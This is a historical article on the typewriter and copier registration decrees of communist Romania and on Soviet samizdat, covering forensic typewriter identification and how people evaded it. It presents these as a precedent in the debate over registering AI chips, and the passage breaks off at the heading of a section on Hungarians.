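# Registration of Typewriters and Copying Machines in Communist States as a Precedent for Registering Computing Hardware

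## Background: tracing pages to machines, and the comparison with computing hardware

In the second half of the twentieth century, several communist governments controlled the machines people could use to reproduce text. Some kept an official register of machines, their owners and usually their locations. Some required a licence, which an authority could refuse or withdraw, and some had offices lock their copiers away. They wanted to prevent unauthorised writing or, failing that, to trace it. In the best-known case, a 1983 Romanian decree made typewriter owners register their machines with the militia, the ordinary police. Several proposals would now have governments register the computer chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, and critics cite the typewriter rules as a precedent.

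### Samizdat and carbon paper

Soviet writers could publish legally only through censored state publishing houses. People got around them through samizdat, roughly "self-publishing" in Russian, by copying uncensored texts and passing them on privately. The historian Benjamin Nathans's encyclopedia article *Samizdat* (2018) traces the word to 1953. The Moscow poet Nikolai Glazkov could not get his poems past the censors, so he typed them, sewed the pages into volumes and gave them a mock imprint that meant "by myself publisher". Ann Komaromi's *About Samizdat*, from the University of Toronto Libraries, repeats the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky's summary that one writes, edits, censors, publishes and distributes the text oneself, and then sits in jail for it oneself. Gateway to Russia's *Samizdat* counts more than 8,000 convictions between 1956 and 1987 under the two laws that prosecutors often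 used against people who spread such texts.

Most Soviet samizdat was typed on typewriters, as Komaromi explained in an interview with Kristen Alfaro. The typist stacked sheets of thin onionskin paper with carbon paper between them, rolled the stack into the machine and struck the keys hard, so that one typing printed every sheet. Accounts differ on how many copies this made. *About* (2026), on the website A Chronicle of Current Events, quotes a line by the songwriter Alexander Galich that puts the number at four for an Erika, an East German typewriter. Gateway to Russia puts the limit at five clear copies for a typewriter and three for a ballpoint pen, while an essay in The New York Review of Books mentions stacks of ten or fifteen sheets.

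Four copies is very few, but each reader could retype the text. Suppose each typing gives four copies and every holder retypes the text once. The first round gives 4 copies from one typing, the second gives 16 from four, and the third gives 64 from sixteen, for a total of 84 copies from 21 typings. With k copies per typing and n rounds, there are (kⁿ − 1)/(k − 1) typings and k times as many copies. At six copies per typing, three rounds yield 258 copies from 43 typings. Real chains must have produced fewer copies, since some readers didn't retype the text. If half the holders retype, three rounds at four copies per typing yield only 28 copies from 7 typings.

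The *Chronicle of Current Events*, a bulletin on human rights abuses that ran from 1968 to 1983, spread in this way. According to The New York Review of Books, its first editor, the poet Natalya Gorbanevskaya, had earlier typed a collection of her own poems as many as eight times, making four copies each time, for a first run of 32. For the first issue of the *Chronicle*, which was twenty closely typed pages, she made seven carbon copies, gave six to friends to retype and gave one to a Western correspondent. *The "Chronicle" in Russian*, on the website A Chronicle of Current Events, describes a first batch of one top copy and five carbons. The two accounts differ on the number of carbons but agree that six copies went out for retyping. No issue carried a postal address. Readers with news for the editors gave it to whoever had given them their copy, who passed it back up the chain.

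Retyping also made it harder for the police to trace a text, because each new typing carries the marks of a different machine. In the example with 84 copies, only the first four come from the author's typewriter, so a copy seized at random would have a 1 in 21 chance of coming from that machine. In all other cases, even a perfect identification would lead to a reader who had retyped the text, and the police would have to work back to the author by other means.

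### How an examiner links a page to a typewriter

Tracing typed pages to machines is almost as old as the commercial typewriter. Bradford and Bradford (1992), in *A History of Forgery*, date the first American court case on it to 1893, two years after Arthur Conan Doyle had Sherlock Holmes expose a man through a slurred "e" and a defective tail on the "r". The technique works because the type in an ordinary typebar machine sits on the ends of about 44 separate metal bars. Each keystroke throws one bar against the ribbon and the paper, so every bar picks up its own bends, looseness and damage.

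*Examination of a Typewritten Document* (FBI, 1981), by special agents David Attenberger and Gary Kanaskie, describes the laboratory procedure. The examiner first checks the horizontal spacing, most commonly ten or twelve characters to the inch in the United States, and then the typeface. If no character on the page is unique to one manufacturer, the examiner searches a file of known type styles that the FBI had built up over fifty years. The classification schemes in the American Academy of Forensic Sciences' *Questioned Documents Section* (2012) sort type by features such as serifs, weight, proportion and the shapes of certain key characters.

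Interpol had its own card index for classifying typewriters. Gupta and Nehra (1973), in *Assessment of the Interpol Typewriter Classification System*, tested it on specimens from 85 randomly selected typewriters in India. They added 34 cards for machines made in India or imported, which matters because an examiner can only find typefaces already in the index. They reported a high rate of successful identification when the typed text was reasonably long.

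A match at this stage narrows the machine to one make and model, or often to several. ECAL's *The Manufacture of Type for Typewriters in Switzerland* (2024) describes three Swiss firms that supplied type to IBM, Remington, Olivetti and other manufacturers. The FBI warned that, because of such shared suppliers, different brands could carry identical type. Police experts dealt directly with the Swiss firms and influenced the shapes of some letters.

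Examiners identify an individual typewriter by its defects. The standard from SWGDOC (2013), an American working group of document examiners, lists letters that print too high, too low, too far left or right, or at a tilt, as well as uneven printing and damaged type. A single defect is weak evidence because many machines may share it, but a combination can be very rare. If five defects each occur on one machine in ten, and they arise independently, then one machine in 100,000 has all five. Assuming independence probably makes the combination look rarer than it is, because heavily used letters such as "e" and "a" are likely to wear on most machines.

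Finally, the examiner compares the questioned text with text from a known machine. The FBI asked investigators to retype the questioned text, including its typing errors, on the suspect typewriter, to record every character on the keyboard through carbon paper, and to note the make, model and serial number. SWGDOC also recommends typing samples with light, medium and heavy keystrokes, because the force changes the impression. The examiner may then identify the machine, eliminate it, give a qualified opinion or reach no conclusion.

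### What a stored sample adds, and when the method fails

All of this assumes that the police already have a particular typewriter in mind. If they keep a type sample, meaning a page from a given machine for comparison with anonymous texts, from every typewriter in a town, along with the owners' names, they can start with an anonymous leaflet and look for its source before they suspect anyone. A sample also remains usable after the owner has sold or destroyed the typewriter. Without one, SWGDOC notes, earlier papers from the missing machine may be the only material for comparison.

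But searching a big file is harder than checking one suspect. If we again use the invented figure of one in 100,000, a match with the typewriter of someone the police already suspected is unlikely to be a coincidence. A search through a file of a million machines, though, would produce about ten matches by chance. A short note that shows only three of the five defects would match about a thousand of them.

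A big file also needs an index. The Zurich cantonal police built one for handwriting, according to a lecture translated in the Joint Publications Research Service's *Crime Detection with the Aid of Script Analysis* (1960). Officers filed each sample under a ten-figure formula based on ten features of the script, such as slant and size, with 81,648 possible values. They took the samples from habitual offenders and others they expected to offend again, a much smaller group than everyone who could write.

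A single typewriter's output also varies. In *The Influence of Variation on Typewriting Identification*, the American examiner Ordway Hilton (1959) showed letters from one document that looked as if two machines had typed them. In another of his examples, a worn serif on one letter printed at different lengths over fifteen consecutive keystrokes. Loose bars, a pitted roller and an unsteady typist all contribute to the variation. Hilton expected the number of carbon copies to add more, which would make samizdat harder to examine because most sheets in a batch were carbons.

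A stored sample also goes out of date unless owners keep supplying fresh pages, because the typewriter continues to wear and a cleaning or repair can remove the feature the police hoped to match. New typewriters have few defects to find. From the early 1960s some typewriters carried all their characters on a single ball, and from the mid-1970s some carried them on a printwheel. Users could move either part from one typewriter to another. The FBI told investigators not to expect many positive identifications from these designs.

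Owners could also deliberately alter the type. Before starting the *Chronicle*, Gorbanevskaya paid someone on the black market to alter the keys of her typewriter so that the authorities could not connect the bulletin with her poems, which she had circulated herself and which could serve as a type sample. Disguising a machine is easier than imitating another one, though forgers have done both. Bradford and Bradford describe a New York lawyer named Risley who had a second Underwood altered to reproduce the defects of his own, but an expert caught him. British wartime forgers had more success when they rebuilt an Olivetti to match a typewriter at an Italian airline. Their fake letter so insulted Brazil's president that he cancelled the airline's landing rights.

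Even a correct match identifies a machine and not the person who used it. In one case from the Zurich lecture, investigators suspected the wrong man in an office. Experts cleared him by comparing how hard he and a colleague struck the keys, and found that the colleague was the culprit.

Typewriter matches are less useful to a secret police force that has other sources of information and does not have to satisfy a sceptical judge. On 11 June 1968, six weeks after the date on the first issue of the *Chronicle*, the KGB told the party leadership that Gorbanevskaya, Pavel Litvinov, Pyotr Yakir and others had prepared it. The memorandum, which appears in the Bukovsky Archive's *A Chronicle of Current Events* (2016), cites "operational information", a phrase that usually covers informers and surveillance. According to The New York Review of Books, Gorbanevskaya's role was also an open secret among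 dissidents. At her trial in 1970, the defence lawyer argued that nobody had proved any connection between her and the bulletin, but the court found her guilty.

Western police used the same forensics without a general register of owners. The FBI kept a file of type styles, and its agents took samples from machines already under suspicion. Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, similarly uses a computerised collection of samples to identify the kind of machine that filled in a document, and can then use individual features to tie the text to a machine that officers have seized. With a file of samples from every owner, by contrast, the police link each sample to a name before anyone has committed an offence.

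### Four powers over a machine

"Typewriter registration" can involve four different powers, and a government may have any of them without the others.

| Power | What the authority gets | What it can do with this power alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Listing the machine | The owner's name and usually the machine's location | Count machines, visit owners, notice undeclared machines |
| Licensing the owner | A decision on who may own or use a machine | Refuse or disarm a person before that person has written anything |
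| Holding a sample of output | A page for comparison with anonymous texts | Test whether an anonymous text came from that machine |
| Controlling supplies | A hold on paper, ribbons, stencils, ink or repairs | Limit how much people can copy, without knowing who they are |

To trace an anonymous page to a stranger, police need both the list of owners and the type samples. With only the list, they know who has a machine but not who typed the page. With only samples that have no names attached, they can narrow the search to a kind of machine, which is roughly the position of the FBI and the BKA. Licensing requires no forensics and is the more direct form of political control, because an official can reject an applicant as unreliable. Supplies matter most for duplicating machines (stencil duplicators, spirit duplicators, photocopiers and anything else that makes many copies of a page), because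 these use paper and ink in bulk. Samizdat typists needed much less. Onionskin was not always available, as Komaromi told Alfaro, and people typed on whatever paper they could find.

### The comparison with AI chips

An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations used to train and run AI models, mostly huge numbers of multiplications and additions done in parallel. Compute is the amount of calculation a developer has available or uses. Training the most capable models takes many thousands of these chips, and a few companies make nearly all of them. Some people therefore want governments to register the chips, which are physical objects that officials can count, whereas software is easy to copy and hide. A register would show who has enough compute to build a powerful model. Critics answer that AI chips are general-purpose hardware, which means they have many uses and a rule about the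 chips affects all of them. Typewriters were general-purpose too. A government that listed them was listing machines that could produce an invoice or a love letter as well as the *Chronicle*. The critics' warning is strongest if a chip register would also bring licensing, samples of output or control of supplies.

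## Romania's registration rules of 1950 and 1983

Romania set up a register of typewriters twice. The first decree came on 9 July 1950, two and a half years after the king abdicated and parliament declared a People's Republic. The government apparently wanted a list of machines so that it could confiscate them. The second decree came in 1983, under Nicolae Ceaușescu. By then the government also wanted yearly samples of type, a say over who could buy a typewriter, and control over repairs and duplicating supplies.

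### The decree of 9 July 1950

The CIA's *Purpose of Decree of 9 July 1950 Requiring Owners of Typewriters* (1950) is a one-page intelligence report marked unevaluated, meaning that no analyst had yet judged whether it was true. According to the CIA, owners had to register typewriters and reproduction machines with the militia, apparently within the same month. The government wanted to stop people it did not trust from keeping such machines, and it planned to confiscate them after registration. It hoped to stop leaflets attacking the government, calls for sabotage, and insulting letters to officials of the government and of the communist party, then called the Romanian Workers' Party.

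The insulting letters to ministers stand out on that list because each needed only one typewriter and one sheet of paper, while a leaflet campaign takes a duplicating machine or a lot of typing. If the CIA's information was right, the government worried about ordinary typewriters too, not only about machines that could turn out hundreds of copies.

The militia needed only names and addresses to confiscate typewriters, and the CIA did not mention type samples. The plan was obviously flawed because people already typing leaflets had good reason not to register. The CIA gave no figures for registrations or seizures, and its source may have been guessing at the motive.

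The fate of the 1950 rules is unclear. When the interior ministry set up the new register in 1983, it told every organisation to submit all its typewriters, including broken ones, and cited only the new decree. The old register had probably lapsed or covered too few machines to be worth keeping, since officials with a current list could have updated it instead. But a new system with new forms might have required a fresh count anyway.

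### Decree No. 98 and its purpose

The Council of State issued the 1983 decree. Joseph Voyame, the UN's special rapporteur on Romania, described the Council in *Question of the Violation of Human Rights and Fundamental Freedoms* (1989) as a permanent body chaired by Ceaușescu, in a country whose parliament usually met only twice a year. The decree is usually cited as Decree No. 98 of 28 March 1983, and the interior ministry's regulations from that May confirm the number and year.

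The first foreign reports are consistent with a late-March date for the decree. The American-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty covered new restrictions on typewriters and copying machines in its *Situation Report* (1983) on Romania, dated 18 April. Time's *The Last Page in the Typewriter* reported that the decree took effect on 28 April, and described it as an order to all citizens to register their typewriters with the police.

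Time also reported that the official purpose was to stop troublemakers from typing anti-communist leaflets, which is close to what the CIA had reported in 1950. However, the Time piece is a humorous essay on the decline of the manual typewriter that opens with the Romanian news. It is good evidence that the news had reached American readers by the spring of 1983, but a poor guide to the law. The ministry's regulations give no political reason. The closest provision is an instruction that organisations use duplicating materials only in their own interest.

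Romanian law already punished people for leaflets against the regime. According to Voyame, Article 166 of the Penal Code carried 5 to 15 years in prison for propaganda or action that sought to change the socialist order. The Press Act also banned publishing false or alarmist information or anything hostile to the regime. The decree added control over the machines, so that the authorities could act against an owner or a typewriter before anyone had produced an illegal text.

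The 1983 decree was one of many on everyday conduct. The sociologist Pavel Câmpeanu described several others in *Birth and Death in Romania* (1986). A decree of October 1981 set prison terms of six months to five years for buying more than a month's worth of food. Another, that December, set terms of up to two years for workers who left the factory without permission or brought in cigarettes or matches. Câmpeanu, who had once shared a prison cell with Ceaușescu, smuggled the article out of Romania. The New York Review of Books withheld his name and passed him off as a writer who often travelled in the region.

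### Offices gave notice, but individuals needed permission

Most of the detailed rules are in Regulation No. 2107, which the interior minister, George Homoștean, signed on 11 May 1983 under Article 31 of the decree. The official gazette printed it on 17 May. It has 18 articles and eight model forms, and deals mainly with "socialist units" (state enterprises, institutions and cooperatives) and other organisations. It also covers private owners when they buy, sell or repair a typewriter.

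An organisation had to ask the local militia to register its typewriters within 90 days of the decree's publication. The duty covered machines in any condition, even those kept only as historical objects. The organisation submitted three copies of a list giving each machine's brand, serial number and other identifying details, such as whether it was portable or electric or had a wide carriage. The militia's written confirmation served as proof of registration. If the decree was published at the end of March, the deadline fell in late June, so an office that waited for the official forms had about six weeks to count its machines.

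After that the organisation had to keep the list up to date. It had five days to report a new typewriter. If a typewriter moved to another address or organisation, both the sender and the recipient had to report it within five days, so the militia had two letters to compare. An organisation that noticed a typewriter was missing had 24 hours to report it in writing. Managers also had to make sure that only designated people used the machines.

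None of these articles lists grounds on which the militia could refuse to let an office keep its typewriter, so for organisations the system was close to a pure register. For private individuals it was a licensing system, because under Article 9 a shop could sell them a typewriter only if the militia had certified in writing that they could buy one.

According to the usual account, which goes beyond the ministry's regulations, the decree excluded people with a criminal record and anyone whose conduct endangered public order or state security. The second ground is more important because an official could apply it to someone who had never broken a law. According to the same account, the decree also forbade owners to lend or rent out their typewriters. Associated Press' *From typewriters registered with police to smart phones* (2014) adds that owners had to explain to the police why they needed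 a typewriter.

The regulations provided for typewriter sales to individuals, although the Associated Press also reported that nobody could buy typewriters in the shops. Second-hand consignment shops had to keep a ledger of the seller's name and address, the document that entitled the seller to own the typewriter, the buyer, and the document that permitted the sale. But Romania in the 1980s was short of most consumer goods, so the Associated Press may well have described correctly what shoppers found.

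### The yearly type sample

Article 15 required every organisation to type a sample sheet on each of its typewriters at the start of the year, and on any typewriter it acquired or repaired during the year. The model form has spaces for the typewriter's type, brand and serial number, and for the date of the sample. Below these, the typist typed every key, row by row, first in lower case and then in capitals, and added a passage chosen by the organisation that used every key.

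Some rows on the form have an "h" between every two characters, so the top row of letters begins "qhwhehrh". The ministry didn't explain why, but the pattern makes sense as a forensic aid, because an examiner can easily see which characters are out of line when each has the same letter on both sides.

Organisations had to keep the sheets for five years, even if they had stopped using the typewriter. An office with 20 typewriters would add 20 sheets a year and hold 100 after five years. The yearly sheets also recorded wear on the type. An examiner could compare a leaflet found in the autumn of 1985 with the sheets from January 1985 and January 1986. If a letter was intact on the first sheet but chipped on both the leaflet and the second sheet, the examiner could still match the leaflet to the typewriter, and the chip would help to date the leaflet.

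The sample sheets stayed in the organisation's office for secret documents or, if there was no such office, with someone the manager had chosen. The militia had the list of machines, but the regulations did not require workplaces to send it copies of the samples. Officers who wanted to check a leaflet against every typewriter in a town would have had to collect the sheets from each workplace. They probably had help there, since, according to Câmpeanu, the secret police had an officer with a permanent desk in nearly every establishment.

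When a typewriter moved to another organisation, its sheets for the past five years went with it. When an organisation scrapped a typewriter, the regulations required a commission that included a militia delegate to watch it being taken apart. The delegate took away the arms that carried the letters, figures and symbols, and the organisation could salvage the rest. This gave the militia the only parts that could identify a page and prevented anyone from fitting them to another typewriter.

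Repair shops needed the militia's authorisation to operate and could accept only typewriters with proof of registration or authorisation. Their ledger had a column for the letter, figure or symbol they had repaired. An owner who had privately altered an "e" would therefore have no ledger entry to support a claim that the change came from an ordinary repair.

### Copying machines and supplies

The regulations covered Xerox machines, Gestetner stencil duplicators, Shapirographs (another kind of office duplicator), heliographs (which copied plans onto light-sensitive paper) and similar machines. In the first five days of each month, makers, importers and sellers had to give the militia the type, brand and serial number of each machine and the name of the organisation that had received it. The organisation also had to report the machine within five days of buying or building it. The militia could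 then compare the two reports to look for copiers that had left a factory or a port but that no organisation had reported.

| | Typewriters | Copying machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturers and sellers | Registration with the militia | Monthly report of machines and their recipients |
| Organisations that owned machines in spring 1983 | Registration within 90 days | Own ledger of machines |
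| New or moved machines | Notice within five days | Notice within five days |
| Private buyers | Written certificate from the militia | No procedure for buying one |
| Sample of output | Every year, and after acquisition or repair | None |
| Scrapping | Militia delegate present, who took the type | Notice within five days |
| Loss | Notice within 24 hours | Notice within 24 hours |

Copiers needed no type sample because a photocopy shows the type of the original, and a stencil shows the type of the typewriter that cut it. The militia could trace such a text only through the typewriter register, if at all. The regulations instead restricted access to copiers, allowing only designated staff to use them and providing no procedure for a private person to buy or register one.

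Organisations also had to record and lock up materials for reproducing text. The ministry gave stamps, rubber letters, alloys, mixtures and printing pastes as examples. Rubber letters were presumably included because a person could set them by hand and print a slogan without a machine. The examples do not include typing paper, ribbons or carbon paper, the supplies a samizdat typist used most. The ministry may have thought that every office used too much of these to keep count.

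### What an owner risked

The ministry's regulations contain no fines or prison terms. In practice they worked largely by denying service to people without the required documents. An owner without papers could not get a typewriter repaired or sell it through a consignment shop, and no one could buy a typewriter from a shop without a certificate. These rules gave people a reason to register even if they doubted that the militia would ever search their homes. They had less effect on someone who had a typewriter in good condition and never meant to sell it.

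An owner also had to consider the much heavier penalties under Article 166 for what a typewriter might produce.

### One owner's year

A hypothetical translator named Elena works in a factory office in Cluj in 1985 and has an old portable typewriter at home. The factory owns twelve typewriters. In January a designated typist makes a sheet for each of them, and the woman who looks after secret documents files the sheets with those from earlier years. Elena has to take her own typewriter to the militia station, where an officer checks its type and asks why she needs the machine. She says she translates in the evenings.

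If the "r" on an owner's portable typewriter broke, the repair shop would ask for her authorisation, copy its number into the ledger and note that it had replaced the "r". Article 15 could also mean that the shop had to take a typed sample from every typewriter it repaired.

If a factory moves a typewriter to its own warehouse across town, both sites must write to the militia within five days because the address has changed, and the old sheets go with the machine. If a typewriter goes missing, the manager must report it by the next day. If it then turns up, the factory must send another letter.

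In November Elena decides to get rid of her portable typewriter because keeping it is too much trouble. She can't leave it with a friend, if the usual account of the ban on lending is right. She takes it to a consignment shop, which records her name, address and papers. A schoolteacher wants to buy it but must first get a certificate from the militia. If the militia refuses, the typewriter stays unsold. By the end of the year the authorities have dealt with Elena or her typewriter at least three times, although she has written nothing that anyone could object to.

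### The evidence for annual inspection

Elena's visit to the militia station is based on accounts from outside the regulations. Article 15 requires a yearly sheet for typewriters that belonged to organisations but does not cover private owners. The most specific account for private owners is by Câmpeanu, who wrote in 1986 that people had to register all typewriters and bring them to the police station every year to show that nobody had tampered with the keys. An officer could hardly check that without an earlier page for comparison, so Câmpeanu's account implies that the police kept samples from private typewriters.

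Câmpeanu is a good witness because he lived in Romania and wrote while the decree was in force, but he probably exaggerated when he wrote "all typewriters". Under the regulations, the factory in the example would make its twelve sheets on the premises and did not have to take twelve typewriters to the police station. Most likely, private owners took their machines to the police, while organisations did the yearly paperwork themselves.

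Voyame reported in December 1989 that the authorities strictly regulated the ownership and use of typewriters and photocopiers and checked them every year. Romania declared his mandate null and void, so he had to work from outside the country, relying on documents, organisations abroad and testimony, including interviews in Hungary that September with Romanians who had recently left. He included the claim in his summary of alleged violations without naming a source. Photocopiers had no type to sample, so their yearly check can only have meant reviewing the records or inspecting the machines.

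In a slightly different account, published by the Associated Press 25 years after the revolution, owners had to register every year and explain why they needed a typewriter. If that is accurate, the militia could use the yearly visit to reconsider each owner's permission as well as to make a forensic check, and an owner who had fallen out of favour could lose that permission. In all three accounts the control was annual, and the regulations for organisations followed the same yearly cycle. These sources don't show how consistently local militia stations carried out the checks.

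### Repeal

Sources usually cite Decree-Law No. 1 of 26 December 1989 as the end of the decree. In it, the new leadership cancelled a batch of Ceaușescu's laws the day after his execution. The country was still in turmoil. That afternoon Ion Iliescu, the head of the new governing council, appeared on television partly because he had heard rumours that he and his colleagues might be dead, the newspaper Adevărul (1989) reported the next day.

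The bans on contacts with foreigners and on holding foreign currency lasted slightly longer. The new leadership lifted them on 30 December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Romania Lifts Ban on Foreign Contacts, Money* (1989). The typewriter decree had been in force for almost six years and eight months when it ended, eight days after Voyame submitted his report to the UN on 18 December.

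## How the Romanian register was enforced and evaded

From 1983 to 1989 the Romanian militia had a list of typewriters, workplaces kept sheets of sample type, and the Securitate, the secret police, worked hard to find out who wrote anonymous letters and leaflets. In the best-known cases, officers searched the homes of people they had watched for years or caught someone with the leaflets in hand, rather than matching a leaflet to a sample and arresting the typewriter's owner. The register may still have frightened people out of typing anything, but that is much harder to measure.

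### The search for anonymous authors

The Securitate was searching the mail for anonymous authors long before 1983. According to a 1956 description of its mail-control directorate, published in Hungarian as *Az „F” Főosztály szervezeti felépítése és hatásköre*, the directorate was responsible for finding counter-revolutionary leaflets in the mail and trying to identify their authors by handwriting.

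From 1973 a successor called Special Unit "S" did this work. *Securitatea și Secretul Corespondenței*, a history from the Romanian postal service, lists the unit's seven services. One combined interception with handwriting analysis, three checked domestic and foreign mail, and one kept records of the people whose mail the officers wanted. The other two were a laboratory and a service for "writings", a term that could include typed documents.

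Officers looked for envelopes posted in batches, false return addresses and oddly placed stamps. Some writers posted their letters while on holiday or a work trip so that the postmark would not show their home town.

The historian Liviu Zgârciu studied the unit's office in Alba county, where 12 officers worked from post office buildings in the early 1980s. Another 63 collaborators and informers helped them identify the senders of letters. In the first three months of 1980 they intercepted 8,629 letters linked to 728 people and wrote 248 notes on what they found. That is about eight letters per officer per day, and one note for every 35 letters.

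Even with these resources, the Securitate could be slow to find an author. In 1973 someone began leaving slips of paper around the city of Arad that urged young people to act against the regime. The Securitate took almost a year to find the author.

Type samples gave the police something to compare with typed letters. The state already had handwriting from nearly everyone, since people filled in forms by hand for schools, employers and the police. The Security Services Archive's *How to Identify an Anonymous Writer* describes a Czechoslovak case in which State Security took handwriting for comparison from an informer file connected with the suspect. A Romanian who typed a letter avoided that kind of comparison unless the police had a page typed on the same machine.

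But the police still needed a short list of suspects, which they got from postmarks, informers and the letter's content. Internal instructions from April 1985, which Poșta Română quotes, required Unit "S" to put a letter back in the post if the officers reviewing it did not reply within 24 hours. That was too little time to collect the sample sheets from every office in a town, so the unit would have had to copy the letter first or get a senior officer's approval to keep it.

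Nobody appears to have published a count of the authors whom the Securitate found through type samples. The literature on the Securitate is thin in general. Fifteen years after Ceaușescu's fall, Stan, in *Inside the Securitate Archives*, counted only a handful of books and articles on it in English. The available numbers are mostly about mail. According to Poșta Română, the authorities held back 3,200 suspicious items nationwide between January and September 1986, or about 12 a day, most of them addressed to Radio Free Europe.

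Officers could stop those letters without knowing who had written them. Liviu Țăranu, a researcher at the council that holds the Securitate's files, said in Radio Romania International's *Romanians in Correspondence in the ‘80s* (2013) that the Securitate filtered letters to newspapers and party bodies, letting many through and keeping the most hostile ones. He found the originals in its archives. For a regime that mainly wanted to keep a text from spreading, interception achieved much of what a register was meant to do.

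### *Ellenpontok* and the smuggled typewriter

The clearest case of evading identification by type is *Ellenpontok* ("Counterpoints"), a Hungarian-language samizdat periodical from Oradea, a city near the Hungarian border. Its main producers were the philosopher Attila Ara-Kovács, the teacher Antal Károly Tóth and his wife Ilona. The poet Géza Szőcs distributed it in Cluj and Târgu Mureș. The periodical covered human rights and the treatment of Hungarians in Transylvania, where most of Romania's Hungarian minority lived.

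*Transylvanian Hungarian dissent in the 1980s* (Csongor Jánosi, 2022) reconstructs the case from Securitate files, memoirs and interviews. The group typed five copies of each of the first six issues on a typewriter they had secretly brought from Hungary. For issues seven and eight, the Tóths used stencils and a simple Polish duplicator called a *ramka* to make 50 copies of each. The first eight issues totalled only 130 copies. Most of the audience heard the texts on Radio Free Europe, which broadcast the most important ones in November and December 1982.

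Jánosi writes that the smuggled typewriter was not registered with the militia, so nobody could identify it from its type. A search through a file of typing samples would not have found it, but an examiner could still have worked out the make, or matched the pages to the machine if officers had found it.

The date is puzzling because the group began more than a year before the decree of March 1983. Jánosi says the editors started work in February 1982, while OSA Archivum's *Ellenpontok*, a library record, dates the first issue to December 1981. Perhaps the 1950 register had not lapsed completely, or the militia collected samples under some other rule. People who lived through the later 1980s may also have remembered the 1983 rules as older than they were.

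The Securitate didn't need the typewriter to identify suspects. Its Oradea office had opened a file on the local Hungarian literary circle in April 1978. Ara-Kovács had a code name in that file, and Tóth appeared in it from 1979. The Securitate had also watched Szőcs since the late 1970s. When Radio Free Europe began to publicise the periodical, officers already had a good idea whom to visit. According to Jánosi in Radio Romania International's *The “Ellenpontok” Samizdat* (2018), the Securitate searched Szőcs's home in the autumn of 1982, found the source of the periodical there, and went on to the Tóths and to people who had received copies.

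Accounts of what happened next differ. *New Victims of Anti-Hungarian Terror* (1983), published in the Pennsylvania Hungarian émigré periodical *The Eighth Hungarian Tribe*, reported that officers had beaten Szőcs severely and that nobody had seen Ara-Kovács since his arrest on 7 November. Another émigré paper, *Katolikus Magyarok Vasárnapja* (1983), also reported beatings but said that Ara-Kovács and Tóth were home after a couple of days, under orders not to leave Oradea. Jánosi said in the radio interview that the authorities did not arrest the editors. The second account is probably closest to the truth, because Ara-Kovács was free enough to produce a ninth issue in January 1983, and Jánosi's own study reports that Szőcs came home in December 1982 with a leg in plaster.

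The Securitate closed the case on 17 May 1983 with warnings and no indictments. According to Jánosi, this was because the regime did not want to create martyrs after so much attention abroad. By coincidence, the official gazette printed the detailed typewriter regulations on the same day. The decree came about five months after the searches, and this timing is the only evidence that *Ellenpontok* was a reason for it.

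### Leaflets, slogans and a newspaper

Radu Filipescu, an engineer in Bucharest, worked on a much larger scale. According to a biographical dictionary on the website Procesul Comunismului, he made and distributed thousands of leaflets calling on people to gather in Palace Square and demand Ceaușescu's removal. Making 2,000 sheets on a typewriter, five copies at a time, would take 400 typings, so he probably had a faster method.

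The authorities arrested Filipescu on 7 May 1983 while he was putting leaflets into letterboxes, and tortured him during the investigation. *Romanian prisoners* (1985), a reader's letter in The Spectator, gives his sentence as ten years. Because the authorities caught him with the leaflets, they had no need to trace them. The new register could hardly have helped anyway, since the interior minister did not sign the detailed regulations until four days after the arrest.

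Ion Bugan used a typewriter for his leaflets. The World's *How one writer retraced her roots through Romania's secret police records* (2014) follows his daughter Carmen, who obtained more than 4,500 pages of Securitate documents on the family. Officers had bugged the family's home, and they interrogated her about her father when she was 12. The family buried a typewriter, which gave her memoir, *Burying the Typewriter*, its title. According to The World, unregistered typewriters were contraband. Carmen Bugan was born in 1970, so the interrogation happened in 1982 or 1983, which is a second hint that typewriters had to be registered before the 1983 decree.

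Bugan seems to have revealed himself by protesting in public. Amnesty International's *Romania Human Rights Violations in the Eighties* (1987) describes an electrician who drove through central Bucharest with a picture of Ceaușescu and the words "We don't want you, hangman", and who received ten years in prison. Amnesty's summary does not name him, but the episode matches the one-man protest for which Bugan went to jail.

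The last well-known case came in January 1989, when the register was almost six years old. The Securitate arrested Petre Mihai Băcanu, a journalist at the Bucharest daily *România liberă*, and several others who had been preparing a clandestine newspaper since the previous year. By the usual account, the group included a typographer and used printer's type, which typewriter samples could not trace. The rules on supplies were more relevant, because they made organisations lock up printing materials, including alloys, and printers cast type from a lead alloy. The Securitate made the arrests before the paper reached the public, so it must have learned of the plan from an informer or surveillance.

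Other people avoided machines altogether. In 1981 the teenager Mugur Călinescu wrote slogans on walls and fences in the northern town of Botoșani, and the local Securitate took a few months to catch him, according to Burcea's *Mugur Călinescu (1965-1985)*. Poșta Română reports that in the autumn of 1989 an engineer from Turda, in Transylvania, mailed protest letters to towns around the country for two weeks before the authorities detained him.

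These cases are not representative of the Securitate's work, because historians write about people who became famous, and most of those were already known to the police or acted in public. If the militia used an office's typing sample to find a clerk who had typed one rude letter to a minister, the case would probably appear only in a local file that no historian has used. The known cases show that the Securitate could deal with its most serious opponents without typing samples, but not that the samples never worked.

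### Refused permits and the Bartha case

Reports of what happened to private owners in 1983 come mostly from abroad. In August that year, The Eighth Hungarian Tribe (1983) reported that every private owner had to take their typewriter to the police, who recorded and "fingerprinted" it. It said the police gave permits to people they considered loyal and took other owners' typewriters without compensation. The periodical also quoted an Orlando Sentinel report from 15 April about a ban on typewriters for citizens who posed a "danger to public order or state security". These reports fit the usual account of the decree but don't show how many people the militia refused.

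The periodical named one victim, Ilona Bartha, and called her the first known in Cluj. She was an 84-year-old widow who had one room in a house she shared with six families. Her late husband, a journalist, had left a big old typewriter in the attic. When she reported it at the police station, the officer told her to bring it in. She replied that it was too heavy and that the police could collect it and keep it. A week later the police took the typewriter and arrested her for owning an unregistered machine. According to the periodical, a court sentenced her to three months in jail.

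The Bartha story could be true, but it is best treated as an allegation and is too weak a basis for estimating how often the authorities jailed owners. It includes a name, a street and a believable detail about the typewriter's weight, and a local officer with a new rule to enforce may well have behaved that badly. But its only source is a partisan periodical that gives no date for the arrest and describes the man at the desk as a Securitate officer, although the militia ran the register. The same page carries a story about a young woman in a secret "mental research institute", which the periodical admits it could not confirm. Its earlier report on *Ellenpontok* had the right people but wrongly implied that Ara-Kovács had disappeared.

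If it did happen, the enforcement had nothing to do with dissent. Bartha had written nothing, had come forward on her own and had offered to give the typewriter up. The militia needed people to report old machines, but those who heard about her case might have decided to hide theirs instead.

### Whether the decree bore hardest on Hungarians

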